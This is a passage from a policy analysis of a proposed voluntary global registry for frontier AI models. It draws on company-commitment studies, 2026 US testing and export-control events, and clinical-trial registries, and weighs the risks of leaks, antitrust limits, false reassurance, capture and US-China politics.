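AI companies have been quite willing to sign voluntary pledges. In 2023, 15 of them agreed to eight commitments at the White House, and Apple joined in 2024. For *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that each company had kept its promises. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed on 76% of the scores. The whole team discussed the rest.

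The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. Some of the results bear directly on a registry:

| What the company showed publicly | Companies out of 16 |
|---|---|
| It reported its models' capabilities | 16 |
| It arranged external red-teaming | 8 |
| Its red-teaming covered all the listed kinds of risk | 2 |
| It shared non-public safety information with government | 2 |

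The two companies in each of the last two rows were OpenAI and Anthropic. Wang and colleagues think market forces explain why every company reported capabilities. This roughly fits the disclosure example, which suggests that companies publish much more readily when it helps them sell than when it could expose a weakness.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, had the six highest scores, averaging 74%, compared with 41% for the other companies. They include the biggest developers, which have more staff to do the work and write about it. Some of the commitments also made little sense for other signatories. For example, a company that mostly uses other people's models has few secret weights to protect.

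These figures could be too low, because a zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, and most of the commitments didn't require companies to publish anything. They could also be too high, because several companies got full marks for watermarking audio and images without making models that produce either. Nobody can tell how much of this the companies would have done anyway, which matters most for judging whether the pledge worked.

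Wang and colleagues blame part of the poor record on the pledge's design. It was vague, it asked much the same of very different companies, and the White House set up no way to monitor it. A registry could do better on all three. For example, an entry that offers testers access from 11 January to 5 February is easier to check than "We will invite independent experts."

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the next big pledge, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. This group was more international. Besides the large American developers, it included Zhipu AI from China, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, and G42 from the United Arab Emirates. So developers from rival countries will at least sign the same document. The signatories promised, among other things, to publish a framework for managing severe risks by the following summit, held in Paris in February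 2025.

By December 2025, Stelling and colleagues had twelve such frameworks to assess. They started from the published frameworks instead of checking each signatory, so this number doesn't show what share of signatories complied. They scored the frameworks on 65 criteria, mostly adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

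It isn't surprising that a young industry does badly against standards from aviation, but the typical company also scored only a third of the 54% that a hypothetical company would get by copying the best existing practice on each criterion. Other AI companies had already adopted those practices on paper, so their novelty can't explain the gap. As with the White House study, a company may do more or less than its documents promise.

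Many of the promises in developers' frameworks leave the company free to do as it likes. Most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development. Several companies measure risk against what their competitors are doing, so they could all lower their standards together without anyone breaking a promise. Some weakened their commitments in later versions without clearly explaining why. Developers also have a legal reason to be vague, since California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework.

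Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for risks that nobody has identified yet. Outside testers are particularly useful for finding such risks, so a registry could fill a gap. The record so far suggests that developers would sign up fairly readily, but that complete entries would be much harder to get. A registrar should measure progress by how many developers have completed an outside test rather than how many have joined.

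### The American testing framework

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary testing framework. A developer could ask the government whether a model was good enough at hacking to count as a "covered frontier model". If it was, the developer could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models qualified, with the help of a classified benchmark.

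The order addressed several of developers' concerns. It called for protecting confidential information and intellectual property, and for safeguards against insider leaks. It also ruled out using the framework as a basis for compulsory licensing. *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the order limited the delay from review, after an earlier draft with a much longer review period.

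The gains for developers were less obvious. They would help the government choose which partners got early access, but Law360's *Trump's AI Cyber Directive Leaves Cos. Guessing At Upside* reported doubts that the exchange was attractive enough for the scheme to work. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that officials finished the framework by the deadline. The text was still unpublished in mid-October (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*), so outsiders couldn't tell which models it covered or what developers got in return.

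By late June, before officials had finished the framework, Meta was the only major American developer that hadn't agreed to federal reviews, according to *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026), which drew on New York Times reporting. Meta was in an awkward position because it had no other major holdouts to hide among, whereas outsiders in the disclosure example judge each silent developer by the average of the silent group.

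In August, staff from Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were due to discuss voluntary testing with Trump's advisers, according to Reuters' *Meta, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI to meet with Trump White House* (2026). Meta then signed the September pledge along with Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The pledge calls for independent audits and better internal controls, but it is separate from the testing framework, so Meta's signature doesn't show that the company agreed to government testing. Trump called the pledge "morally binding" but announced no means of enforcing it. "They're going to be policing each other," he told reporters (Scribner, Mills and Curi, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, 2026). There is some reason to doubt that, because a company that polices its rivals bears the whole burden and gets only part of the benefit.

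The government also had more forceful ways to influence developers. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the government barred all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 had been on general release for less than a week. Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) notes that the ban covered Anthropic's foreign employees too. Anthropic said it could comply only by switching the models off for every customer.

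A senior official blamed the export controls on Anthropic's "recklessness" in dealing with the model's vulnerabilities (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Anthropic called the matter a misunderstanding and complained that the directive didn't specify the security concern (AP, 2026, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*). The company accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

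While the ban was still in force, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, saying the government had requested this. It released the model widely after the administration approved it in July.

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these events made the framework "voluntary" in name only. Adam Conner, a vice president at this progressive think tank, wrote both that article and the October one, so they count as a single opinion. Heath (2026) gives the argument some separate support in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, which warned four days before the ban that the order relied on broad executive discretion and sidestepped ordinary rule-making.

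The ban can't have been a punishment for staying out of the new framework, because officials didn't finish it until August. If Meta was the only holdout in June, Anthropic had already agreed to reviews, and cooperating didn't protect it from losing its two best models for nearly three weeks. That is hardly reassuring for other developers, but the ban probably made them more anxious to keep the government happy. OpenAI's decision two weeks later fits this explanation, though the timing is the main evidence for it.

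The framework was therefore voluntary in law, but developers knew that the same government could take their models off the market. By late June, some people in the industry were wishing for a return to Biden-style rules, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). A voluntary scheme that is too unpredictable loses much of its appeal as a way to avoid stricter law.

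The high participation in American reviews is therefore weak evidence that developers would join a global registry, where refusing would cost them much less.

### What medical journals achieved

Medical journals got researchers to join a registry because researchers needed to publish in them. Before 2005, a drug company could run several trials and publish only the ones with good results. Public registries existed, and American law had required some trials to register since 1997, but many didn't.

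In September 2004, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors announced that its members would publish a trial only if the researchers had registered it before enrolling the first patient. The members included The New England Journal of Medicine, The Lancet and JAMA. The rule applied to trials that began enrolling from 1 July 2005, and researchers with older trials had until 13 September 2005 to register them.

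Deborah Zarin, Tony Tse and Nicholas Ide tracked the result in *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005* (2005). ClinicalTrials.gov, the American government's registry, grew by 73%, from 13,153 trials on 20 May to 22,714 on 11 October. Many of the additions were older trials registered to meet the deadline, so the registry couldn't keep growing at that speed. But the change lasted, and in 2007 the editors reported that the registry had passed 40,000 trials and was still gaining more than 200 a week.

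The reward of publication outweighed the burden of listing. The journals also acted together, so none had to worry about losing its best papers to a less demanding rival.

But the entries were often poor. Of the trials that industry registered during those months, 24% left the main outcome blank, though it is recorded so that researchers can't choose a flattering result afterwards. *Comparison of Registered and Primary Outcomes in Randomized Controlled Trials* (Mathieu et al., 2009) checked 323 published trials and found that only 147 were adequately registered. In 46 of those (31%), the published main outcome didn't match the registered one. The journals had made registration a condition of publication, but they evidently didn't check it very carefully.

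The comparison with clinical trial registries has two weaknesses. Developers would need a much bigger reward to list a frontier model than sponsors need to register a trial, because listing a model lets strangers attack an unreleased product, while registering a trial only requires filling in a form. Gaps in the registry also matter more when there are so few models. A medical registry that misses a tenth of 20,000 trials is still very useful, but if an AI registry misses two models out of 15, one of them could be the most dangerous.

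The biggest difference is that AI developers don't need a journal to publish their work. They can announce a model on their own website and sell it the same day. The closest equivalents to the journals are probably the big cloud companies, which sell many developers' models to businesses and could refuse to carry unlisted ones. But Microsoft, Google and Amazon also make their own models or own stakes in other developers, so they would have to turn away products they profit from. Large government buyers have less of a conflict of interest. If several governments agreed to buy only models that had completed an outside test, they could give developers a real reason to list without forcing them to.

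Trial registries also differ from a model registry in that they record each test before it starts, so that a bad result can't be dropped without anyone noticing. An AI registry could do the same by publishing a short notice whenever an outside team began work on a model, and another when it finished. This would be a very small burden on developers, and journals and AI conferences could require the notices from academic testers without waiting for developers to agree.

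## What a registry could make worse

A registry could do harm even if every frontier developer joined and filled in its entries honestly. McKernon and colleagues, who support a national registry backed by fines, concede that a registry can contain sensitive information, that heavy reporting could burden both developers and the registrar, and that entries may be inaccurate or useless if nobody faces consequences for bad ones. A voluntary global registry would have no fines, and people in more countries would handle its files.

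### Leaks

A thief couldn't steal a frontier model from the registrar, because the registrar wouldn't have one. The worst thing to lose would be the descriptions of faults that developers haven't fixed yet. Say there are 15 listed models, testers report four serious faults a year in each, and a repair takes 60 days on average. The number of open faults at any time is then

15 × 4 × 60/365 ≈ 10

so a thief who broke in on an ordinary day would find about ten working attacks on the world's most capable models.

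Something similar happened to Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. In 2015 it announced that an attacker had got into the restricted part of its bug database with a privileged user's password. The attacker saw 185 non-public entries, 53 of which described severe vulnerabilities. Mozilla had already fixed 43 of these, but the other 10 were still open, and it concluded that the attacker had used one of them against Firefox users.

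The contact details are risky too. The sample entry for Orrin 3 names people who can approve a test and officers who can suspend the service at any hour. A criminal could pose as an approved tester to get the version without refusal training, or pose as the registrar and ask for a shutdown.

A global registry would be harder to secure than a national one. A government can keep its files on a classified network, vet the staff and prosecute anyone who leaks. An international registrar would probably employ people from rival states, and the country that hosted it could demand the files or secretly take them.

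A registry can best limit the harm from a break-in by storing less. If only the developer and the testers keep the method behind each fault, a thief would get almost no usable attacks from the registry. The developer has the method anyway, so this creates no new place to steal it from. But the registrar could no longer check repairs itself, or see that a trick used on one model also works on another, and would have to ask testers to do both. Splitting control of the reports, for instance by encrypting each one so that the developer and registrar must both agree to open it, would let the registrar do some of this checking itself but would also leave more to steal.

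The risk of leaks is therefore a strong argument against a detailed central archive but a fairly weak one against a short list. Attackers would learn from even a short list that somebody had found a way around Orrin 3's hacking filter, which might encourage them to look for it, but they already try to break popular models without that encouragement.

### What rivals could learn

Rivals wouldn't need to break in if they could read entries as testers, or hire people who had. Several harmless-looking lines in Fennmark's entry would interest them:

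| Line in the entry | What a rival could infer | Safer version |
|---|---|---|
| Test dates and planned release on 1 March | When to launch first | Only the chosen testers see the dates |
| Extra training "mostly for long software tasks" | Which product Fennmark is improving | Mention only changes to safeguards or dangerous abilities |
| Next model: 2 × 10^26 FLOP, finishing in May 2027 | A model with about five times the training compute is coming | Only the registrar sees it, as a range |
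| A way round the biology filter | How the filter works, and a sales argument against Fennmark | A summary after the repair |

Disclosing training compute also reveals roughly what a model cost to train. Orrin 3's main training run would take 20,000 chips about 52 days, or 25 million chip-hours. If chips rent for $2 an hour, the run would cost roughly $50 million.

McKernon and colleagues also concede that rivals who know more about one another may race harder. They cite *Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, which models teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team can improve its chances of winning by skimping on safety. In the model, the danger rises as teams learn more about one another's capabilities, partly because a team has more reason to skimp when it knows the race is close. The model is very simple, and real developers already learn a lot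 from one another's product launches. Still, its result is a good reason to keep plans for future models out of anything rivals can read.

The registrar could deal with most of this by barring rival developers from testing unreleased models. Little would be lost, since OpenAI and Anthropic used released models when they tested each other's work in 2025. People who move between testing groups and developers would be harder to control, though non-disclosure agreements would help.

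### When sharing becomes unlawful

Competition law limits what developers can tell one another, even when they have good reasons to share it. American courts condemn some agreements between competitors outright, such as agreements to fix prices or divide up customers. They judge most exchanges of information by a "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to it.

Safety is a weak defence in antitrust cases. In 1978 the National Society of Professional Engineers argued before the Supreme Court that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings, and lost. An expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks this case may prevent agencies from accepting any loss of competition in exchange for safety.

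Telling Fennmark about a fault in its own model raises no antitrust problem, and warning every developer about a jailbreak that works on all their models is probably lawful. Developers take a greater risk if they swap launch dates or costs, and a greater one still if they agree not to launch until testers have finished, because that could look like an agreement to restrict output. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* warns that such an agreement may be illegal whatever its purpose. Access to cloud services might attract developers to a registry, but if the big cloud companies agreed among themselves to refuse unlisted models, as the medical journals did with unregistered trials, they could be accused of an illegal boycott, so each would have to decide alone.

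A global registry would have to satisfy other countries' laws as well. In 1992 the European Commission banned an exchange that used data from vehicle registration forms to show tractor makers in Britain one another's sales. The EU's highest court upheld the ban in 1998. The tractor market had few sellers, as frontier AI does, so such detailed figures showed each maker what its rivals were doing and made it harder for them to surprise one another. The ban did not require proof that the makers had fixed prices.

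Developers do share some safety information within these limits. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to its director's testimony to Congress (Meserole (2026)). Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes an agreement the members signed in March 2025. It allows members, but no one else, to exchange information about faults such as jailbreaks, about attempts to break into or manipulate models, and about abilities that could cause large-scale harm.

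The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that by February 2026 its members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, under rules meant to protect trade secrets and comply with antitrust law. This is good evidence that rivals can share findings about faults, the part of a registry entry that other developers would most want. The evidence comes from the Forum itself, though, and a commenter in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* notes that the full agreement isn't public.

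Members have been much more hesitant to discuss copying. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April that the three companies were using the Forum to detect Chinese competitors that trained models on their models' answers. But according to Just Security, Meserole testified that members had to be fairly conservative even in discussing how to identify copying, and hadn't discussed how to counter it. Their caution seems reasonable, because copying threatens their sales as well as public safety. About a year after it opened, a channel for safety threats was also helping members protect their products, which suggests that a registry's sharing rules would need watching.

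Lawyers disagree about how much joint safety work antitrust law prevents. Just Security calls fear of the law a central obstacle, and adds that the Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration in late 2024. Its contributors are not neutral, because they helped with a bill to fix the problem. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, finds that the law allows more joint safety work than the debate suggests.

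The U.S. Senate bill *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would protect companies that share information about serious AI risks, if they can prove that they acted in good faith and exclusively for security. The protection wouldn't cover boycotts or price and cost information, so it might not even cover the training compute listed in a registry entry. The bill would also be an awkward fit for a global registry, because the risks it lists include China, Russia, North Korea or Iran acquiring AI in ways that threaten American security.

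A registrar could instead ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. ProMarket explains that a letter doesn't rule out later enforcement but makes it much less likely. Just Security objects that letters often take months. That delay is a serious drawback when companies need to warn one another quickly, but a registrar could get its letter before the registry opens. The letter wouldn't bind private plaintiffs or foreign authorities, so the registrar should still keep prices, costs and launch plans away from rivals. If it does, competition law probably won't stop a registry, though it rules out some ways to make one effective.

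### False reassurance

People may take a listing as a sign that a model is safe even when nobody outside the company has tested it. This would be more likely if registered developers displayed a stamp or logo modeled on the padlock in web browsers, as McKernon and colleagues propose.

The padlock icon in web browsers is a bad precedent for a registry. It showed that the connection to a website was encrypted, but many fraudulent sites also use encryption. In a 2021 Google study, only 11% of participants understood the icon's precise meaning, and Google removed it from Chrome's address bar in 2023.

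Voluntary seals can attract the applicants who least deserve them. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications and Search Results* (2011), the economist Benjamin Edelman compared websites with and without privacy seals. Sites with a seal from TRUSTe, the best-known issuer, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. Dubious sites had the most to gain from a seal, and TRUSTe didn't check applicants closely enough to keep them out. Sites with a rival seal, BBBOnline, which had somewhat stricter requirements, were modestly more likely to be trustworthy.

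Government labels can fail for the same reason. In 2010 the US Government Accountability Office reported that its investigators had submitted 20 fake products to Energy Star, the federal energy-efficiency label, and got approval for 15, including a petrol-powered alarm clock. The programme then began requiring tests in accredited laboratories.

Outside tests help only if they are good enough. If 5 of the 15 listed models were dangerous, a test that passed every safe model but caught only one dangerous one would pass 14 models. Four of those (29%) would be dangerous, only slightly less than the 33% before testing. If it caught four of the five instead, only 1 of the 11 models that passed (9%) would be dangerous. A buyer who sees only "passed" can't tell which of these tests a model took.

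The registrar can do a lot to keep a listing from misleading people. It could refuse to issue a logo, put "no outside test yet" at the top of an entry, and show who tested which version and for how long. It could also mark a result as out of date when the developer changes the model. Expert readers would then be hard to mislead, but a hospital manager who sees "listed on the global registry" in a sales brochure might never open the entry. The registrar should therefore forbid developers from advertising the mere fact that a model is listed.

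Developers have more reason to join a registry if a listing helps them sell, but it will help them sell partly because buyers take it as approval. Rewarding completed tests instead of listings reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, and good design answers this objection less well than any other. The problem is worse across borders. In China, developers of generative AI have to file basic details with a government registry, so buyers there could easily mistake a voluntary registration for the official one.

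### Putting off stronger rules

Politicians who don't want a law can point to a voluntary registry and say the problem is being dealt with. There seemed to be an example in Washington on 29 September 2026. Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the safety pledge that day. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reports that Senator Ted Cruz blocked an AI safety bill from Senator Mark Warner on the same day. Warner had asked for unanimous consent, so one objection was enough to block it.

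The pledge probably wasn't why Congress failed to act. Bipartisan talks had already stalled, according to a story published that morning (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Two weeks earlier, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) had described a Congress without a consensus and a president opposed to regulation. The pledge also leaves room for a law, since it says "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time (quoted in Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

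A pledge also does not necessarily stop regulators from using their existing powers. A day after the signing, Raw Story's *Trump admin quietly opens broad probe after handshake 'self-regulation' deal* (2026) reported that the FTC was investigating safety practices at Anthropic and OpenAI. The story relies on an anonymous official, so it is fairly weak evidence.

Supporters of a registry can reply that voluntary schemes teach lawmakers what to require. For example, two years after the medical journals' rule took effect, Congress extended compulsory registration to many more clinical trials and required researchers to report results. Developers' safety frameworks also began as voluntary documents, and California can now enforce them.

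Lawmakers learn least from a voluntary scheme about whatever developers prefer to keep quiet. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) describes voluntary exchanges with government as "shaped by mutual agreement about what is useful to share". The registrar could partly make up for this by publishing refusals, late repairs and questions developers wouldn't answer, and by setting a date, perhaps three years after opening, for a public review of whether the scheme had worked. If it hadn't, lawmakers would have evidence for a law, though they could still ignore it. With a global registry, politicians in many countries could use the scheme as an excuse not to legislate at the same time. The danger is real, but the American record doesn't show that voluntary schemes have blocked a law that was otherwise about to pass.

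### Who writes the rules and who can afford them

Large developers would know more about frontier models than anyone else, so a registrar would need their advice. They could use that advice to promote entry rules that cover a rival's model, or tests that their own models pass.

Companies have used safety rules against competitors before. In the early 1980s, American makers of steel conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wiring, were facing competition from plastic conduit. A private association was about to approve plastic conduit in its influential electrical code. The steel companies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the change, which lost by 394 votes to 390. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court refused to shield the largest steel conduit producer from antitrust liability. A U.S. Chamber of Commerce expert warns of a long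 history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

Officials already suspect AI companies of something similar. In September 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive asked for rivals to be allowed to coordinate a slowdown, the FTC's chairman said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies seeking both new regulations and antitrust exemptions (Godoy (2026), *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). The administration later called the companies' request "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*), and Hanley and Rao (2026) called it a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. A registry would be much less restrictive than a coordinated slowdown, but one designed by the same companies would probably meet the same suspicion.

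The usual protection against developers controlling a registry is to let them advise but not vote, publish their advice, and give testers and buyers most of the seats. These rules would stop anyone from filling a meeting with supporters to win a vote, but the three largest developers could still threaten to leave and withdraw the models that testers most want to examine. A national regulator with legal powers can ignore such a threat more easily.

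McKernon and colleagues also warn against handing a registry to outside bodies, and would keep it inside government. They cite the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and the American aviation officials who let Boeing certify parts of its own work. But no single government could run a global registry without alarming the others, so it would probably need the kind of independent body that McKernon and colleagues warn against. Capture is therefore a bigger risk for a global voluntary registry than for a national compulsory one, and voting rules only partly reduce that risk.

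Small developers may also struggle with the work. If listing and testing a model takes 100 working days of staff time, that is about 0.9% of the yearly working time of a company with 50 employees, and 0.009% for one with 5,000. The entry rule would exclude most small companies, because few make frontier models, but it would still cover a small team that distilled a very capable model cheaply. The registrar could remove much of the burden by charging nothing, helping with the forms and paying for the testers, but engineers would still spend time answering questions.

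Small developers might even gain from a registry. According to Just Security, the Forum has no start-ups among its members, so start-ups don't get its warnings about jailbreaks. The Forum plans to try sharing them with non-members, starting with other frontier developers. A registry could send warnings to every listed developer, whatever its size. It could also save developers paperwork if governments accepted a global entry instead of their own forms. Otherwise, a small company that sells its model in several countries would have one more form to fill in.

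## Why governments have not agreed on a global registry

A global registry is harder to set up than a national one, which a government can create without other governments' agreement. The countries where frontier developers work would have to let foreigners learn about new models early, and every participating country would have to accept whoever keeps the records.

### Two governments that can say no

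The American and Chinese governments matter far more to a global registry than any others. The United States had about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, according to the first report of the UN's scientific panel on AI, which Tanner, Kerry and colleagues summarise in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). Computing power is only a rough guide to who makes the best models, but nearly all frontier developers are also in these two countries.

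Neither government has a formal veto over a voluntary registry. But the American government showed in June, when it imposed export controls on Anthropic's newest models, that it can stop a developer from serving any foreigners, and few companies would list a model against its wishes. This influence makes the registry's membership much less stable. Suppose ten developers in one country would each join with a probability of 80%. If they decide separately, the expected number of members is eight, and the chance that none joins is 0.2^10, or about one in ten million. If their government decides for all ten and has an 80% chance of agreeing, the expected number is still eight, but the chance that none joins is 20%.

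Governments have a selfish reason to reject a global registry. A model that is very good at finding software flaws is most useful to whoever gets it first. With a month's head start, a country can find and repair flaws in its own power grid and government networks before anyone else can use the model to attack them. It could also attack other countries' networks. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the Trump administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

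The design of the voluntary American testing framework makes more sense if the government mainly wants a head start than if it mainly wants to test models. As Tanner and colleagues point out, the executive order behind it put the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA in charge, and gave NIST, which houses CAISI, only a consulting role. The order gave no purpose for the 30 days of early access beyond deciding whether a model is covered.

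A global registry would shorten a country's head start with models built there. Test dates would tell other countries when a stronger model was coming, and some of their testers would use it before its release. Officials may also worry about theft. Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist at AISI, told The Guardian that AI companies' security wouldn't stop a hostile country from stealing their models (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*). Testing needn't add much to this risk, since testers can use the models on the developer's own servers, but officials who already think the models are poorly guarded will be reluctant to give more people accounts.

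### The dispute over AISI's access

In autumn 2026 even Britain, a close American ally, temporarily lost its place in the queue.

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 at the start of September without testing by AISI. It said at the time that it was working with the US government to extend access to partners at home and abroad. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released the same week, so American developers were still sharing some new models with Britain.

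On 22 September, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to give the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) new models until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that a British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg. A senior American official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before partners got the models, and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". That claim is hard to reconcile with AISI's access to Astra three weeks earlier, unless American officials had already finished testing it.

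President Trump's own, broader explanation was that "globalist" organisations shouldn't interfere in the development of American models, as the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026).

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) could do little because, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) note in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, it has no legal power to make companies share models, and only new legislation could give it that power. Even such a law might not have helped much. It could keep an untested model off the British market, but an American company would still have had to choose between a British demand and a White House request.

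On 11 October, The Telegraph reported that the administration had changed its mind. According to Butcher's summary of the story, AISI regained access to unreleased models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind after private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, but that is the time between the two newspaper stories, so the interruption may have been longer.

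The reversal is less well documented than the request. The President's representatives and the two companies didn't immediately reply when Reuters asked about it, according to The Straits Times. But AISI ran its hacking tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, a model from mid-November, with the cyber safeguards off. AISI is unlikely to have got that version without OpenAI's help, so the two were evidently working together again. It is unclear from the results whether AISI had the model before customers did.

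A 17-day interruption could ruin a test. Suppose Fennmark, the invented developer in the sample entry, were American, and the US government asked for a hold on the morning of 11 January, when outside testing of version 3.2 was due to begin. If the hold lasted 17 days, until 28 January, the testers would have 7 of their 20 working days left. Fennmark could postpone the release, but a voluntary registry would not require it to.

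Testing one after the other would also take time. If a government used its full 30 days first and the registry's testers then had 20 working days, Fennmark would need a finished model about 58 days before release, without counting repairs. A developer in a hurry would probably cut the registry testers' time rather than risk annoying its own government. Running both tests at once would avoid the extra delay, but the government would lose its head start.

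Better vetting by a registrar wouldn't have prevented the dispute, because the American official's reason had nothing to do with AISI's competence. AISI got its access back because a minister could lobby another government on its behalf, and a university group on a registrar's approved list has no minister to do this. A registry entry should therefore name any government whose consent a test needs, and the registrar should mark the test as "on hold" when that consent is missing. The registrar could do so without giving the reason, which the developer may not be free to disclose.

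### What Washington and Beijing want

The American objection to international bodies predates the dispute with Britain. At a UN Security Council debate in September 2025, the United States was alone in opposing multilateral AI governance, according to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, by the Washington think tank CSIS. Michael Kratsios, the President's science and technology adviser, rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. CSIS interpreted this as scepticism about voluntary compacts too, which would make a voluntary registry harder to agree on.

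The administration had already given its reasons in its July 2025 AI Action Plan. It thought international efforts tended to favour burdensome regulation and values that weren't American, and that China's influence over those efforts was growing. It preferred to spread American standards by exporting American technology. Its position was much the same a year later. Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, reports that before the December 2026 leaders' summit in Miami, the White House planned to press the other members of the G20, a group of large economies, not to set up new AI oversight bodies.

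Yet the same administration does sign international agreements on AI. In June 2026 the United States and 34 other countries signed a joint statement on AI at a summit of Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure supply chains for chips and AI. The American testing institute also belongs to an international network. The administration seems to object mainly to bodies it doesn't lead. A registry answerable to the UN General Assembly would therefore have almost no chance, but one that American agencies helped to design might.

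China takes nearly the opposite position. At the 2025 debate its vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, called for standards based on international consensus and criticised "artificially imposed technological barriers", a clear reference to American export controls. China also warned against limiting AI governance to a club of wealthy nations. CSIS thinks the Chinese government sees the UN as a way to weaken American leadership and gain influence. That motive seems at least as likely as a disinterested belief in global rules.

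China is also building an organisation of its own. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to set up the World AI Cooperation Organization. Experts in a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues criticised it for having no Western and few African participants, and at least one described it as more about optics than commitments. The speakers are anonymous, so readers can't tell how many had reasons to be dismissive. In the same month, a Chinese government research academy invited organisations worldwide to pool their methods for evaluating models, which is closer to what a registry needs.

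China's support for a global forum does not mean it would let foreigners test an unreleased Chinese model. China already makes developers file details of generative models at home, but it has not offered to share those files with testers abroad.

Foreign testers can currently test many of China's best models without its permission because the models are open-weight. The AI Security Institute tested the hacking abilities of two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and found that they did about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months. This access may not last, since the experts in Tanner and colleagues' summary saw Chinese companies moving towards staged releases for commercial reasons. If the best Chinese models became closed while the gap kept shrinking, a registry with Chinese members would become much more valuable,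 and probably harder to negotiate.

### The first UN Global Dialogue

The UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, was not set up to create a registry. It brought governments together with companies, researchers and campaigners. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) describes it as a "non-negotiating format", meant for exchanging views rather than drafting treaties. The UN also gave it no new money from the regular budget.

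At the meeting, participants spent two days discussing four themes, including safe and trustworthy AI, and heard the first report of the 40-member scientific panel. The panel's co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, made no policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise its evidence. The United States sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, who talked about adoption, economic growth and liberty. The Dialogue will hold its second session in New York in May 2027 and currently has no mandate to meet after that.

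The consultations beforehand drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, meaning help with skills, computing power and institutions. Most other groups put safety first. A registry of frontier models would give most governments little of what they asked for. A country without a frontier developer or a testing institute could do little more than read the public entries.

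A registrar could make the scheme more attractive by reserving some tests for teams from such countries and paying for their training. This would also improve the tests, since the sample entry lists languages other than English as a gap. A team in Nairobi or Jakarta is well placed to check whether a model that refuses a dangerous request in English answers it in Swahili or Indonesian.

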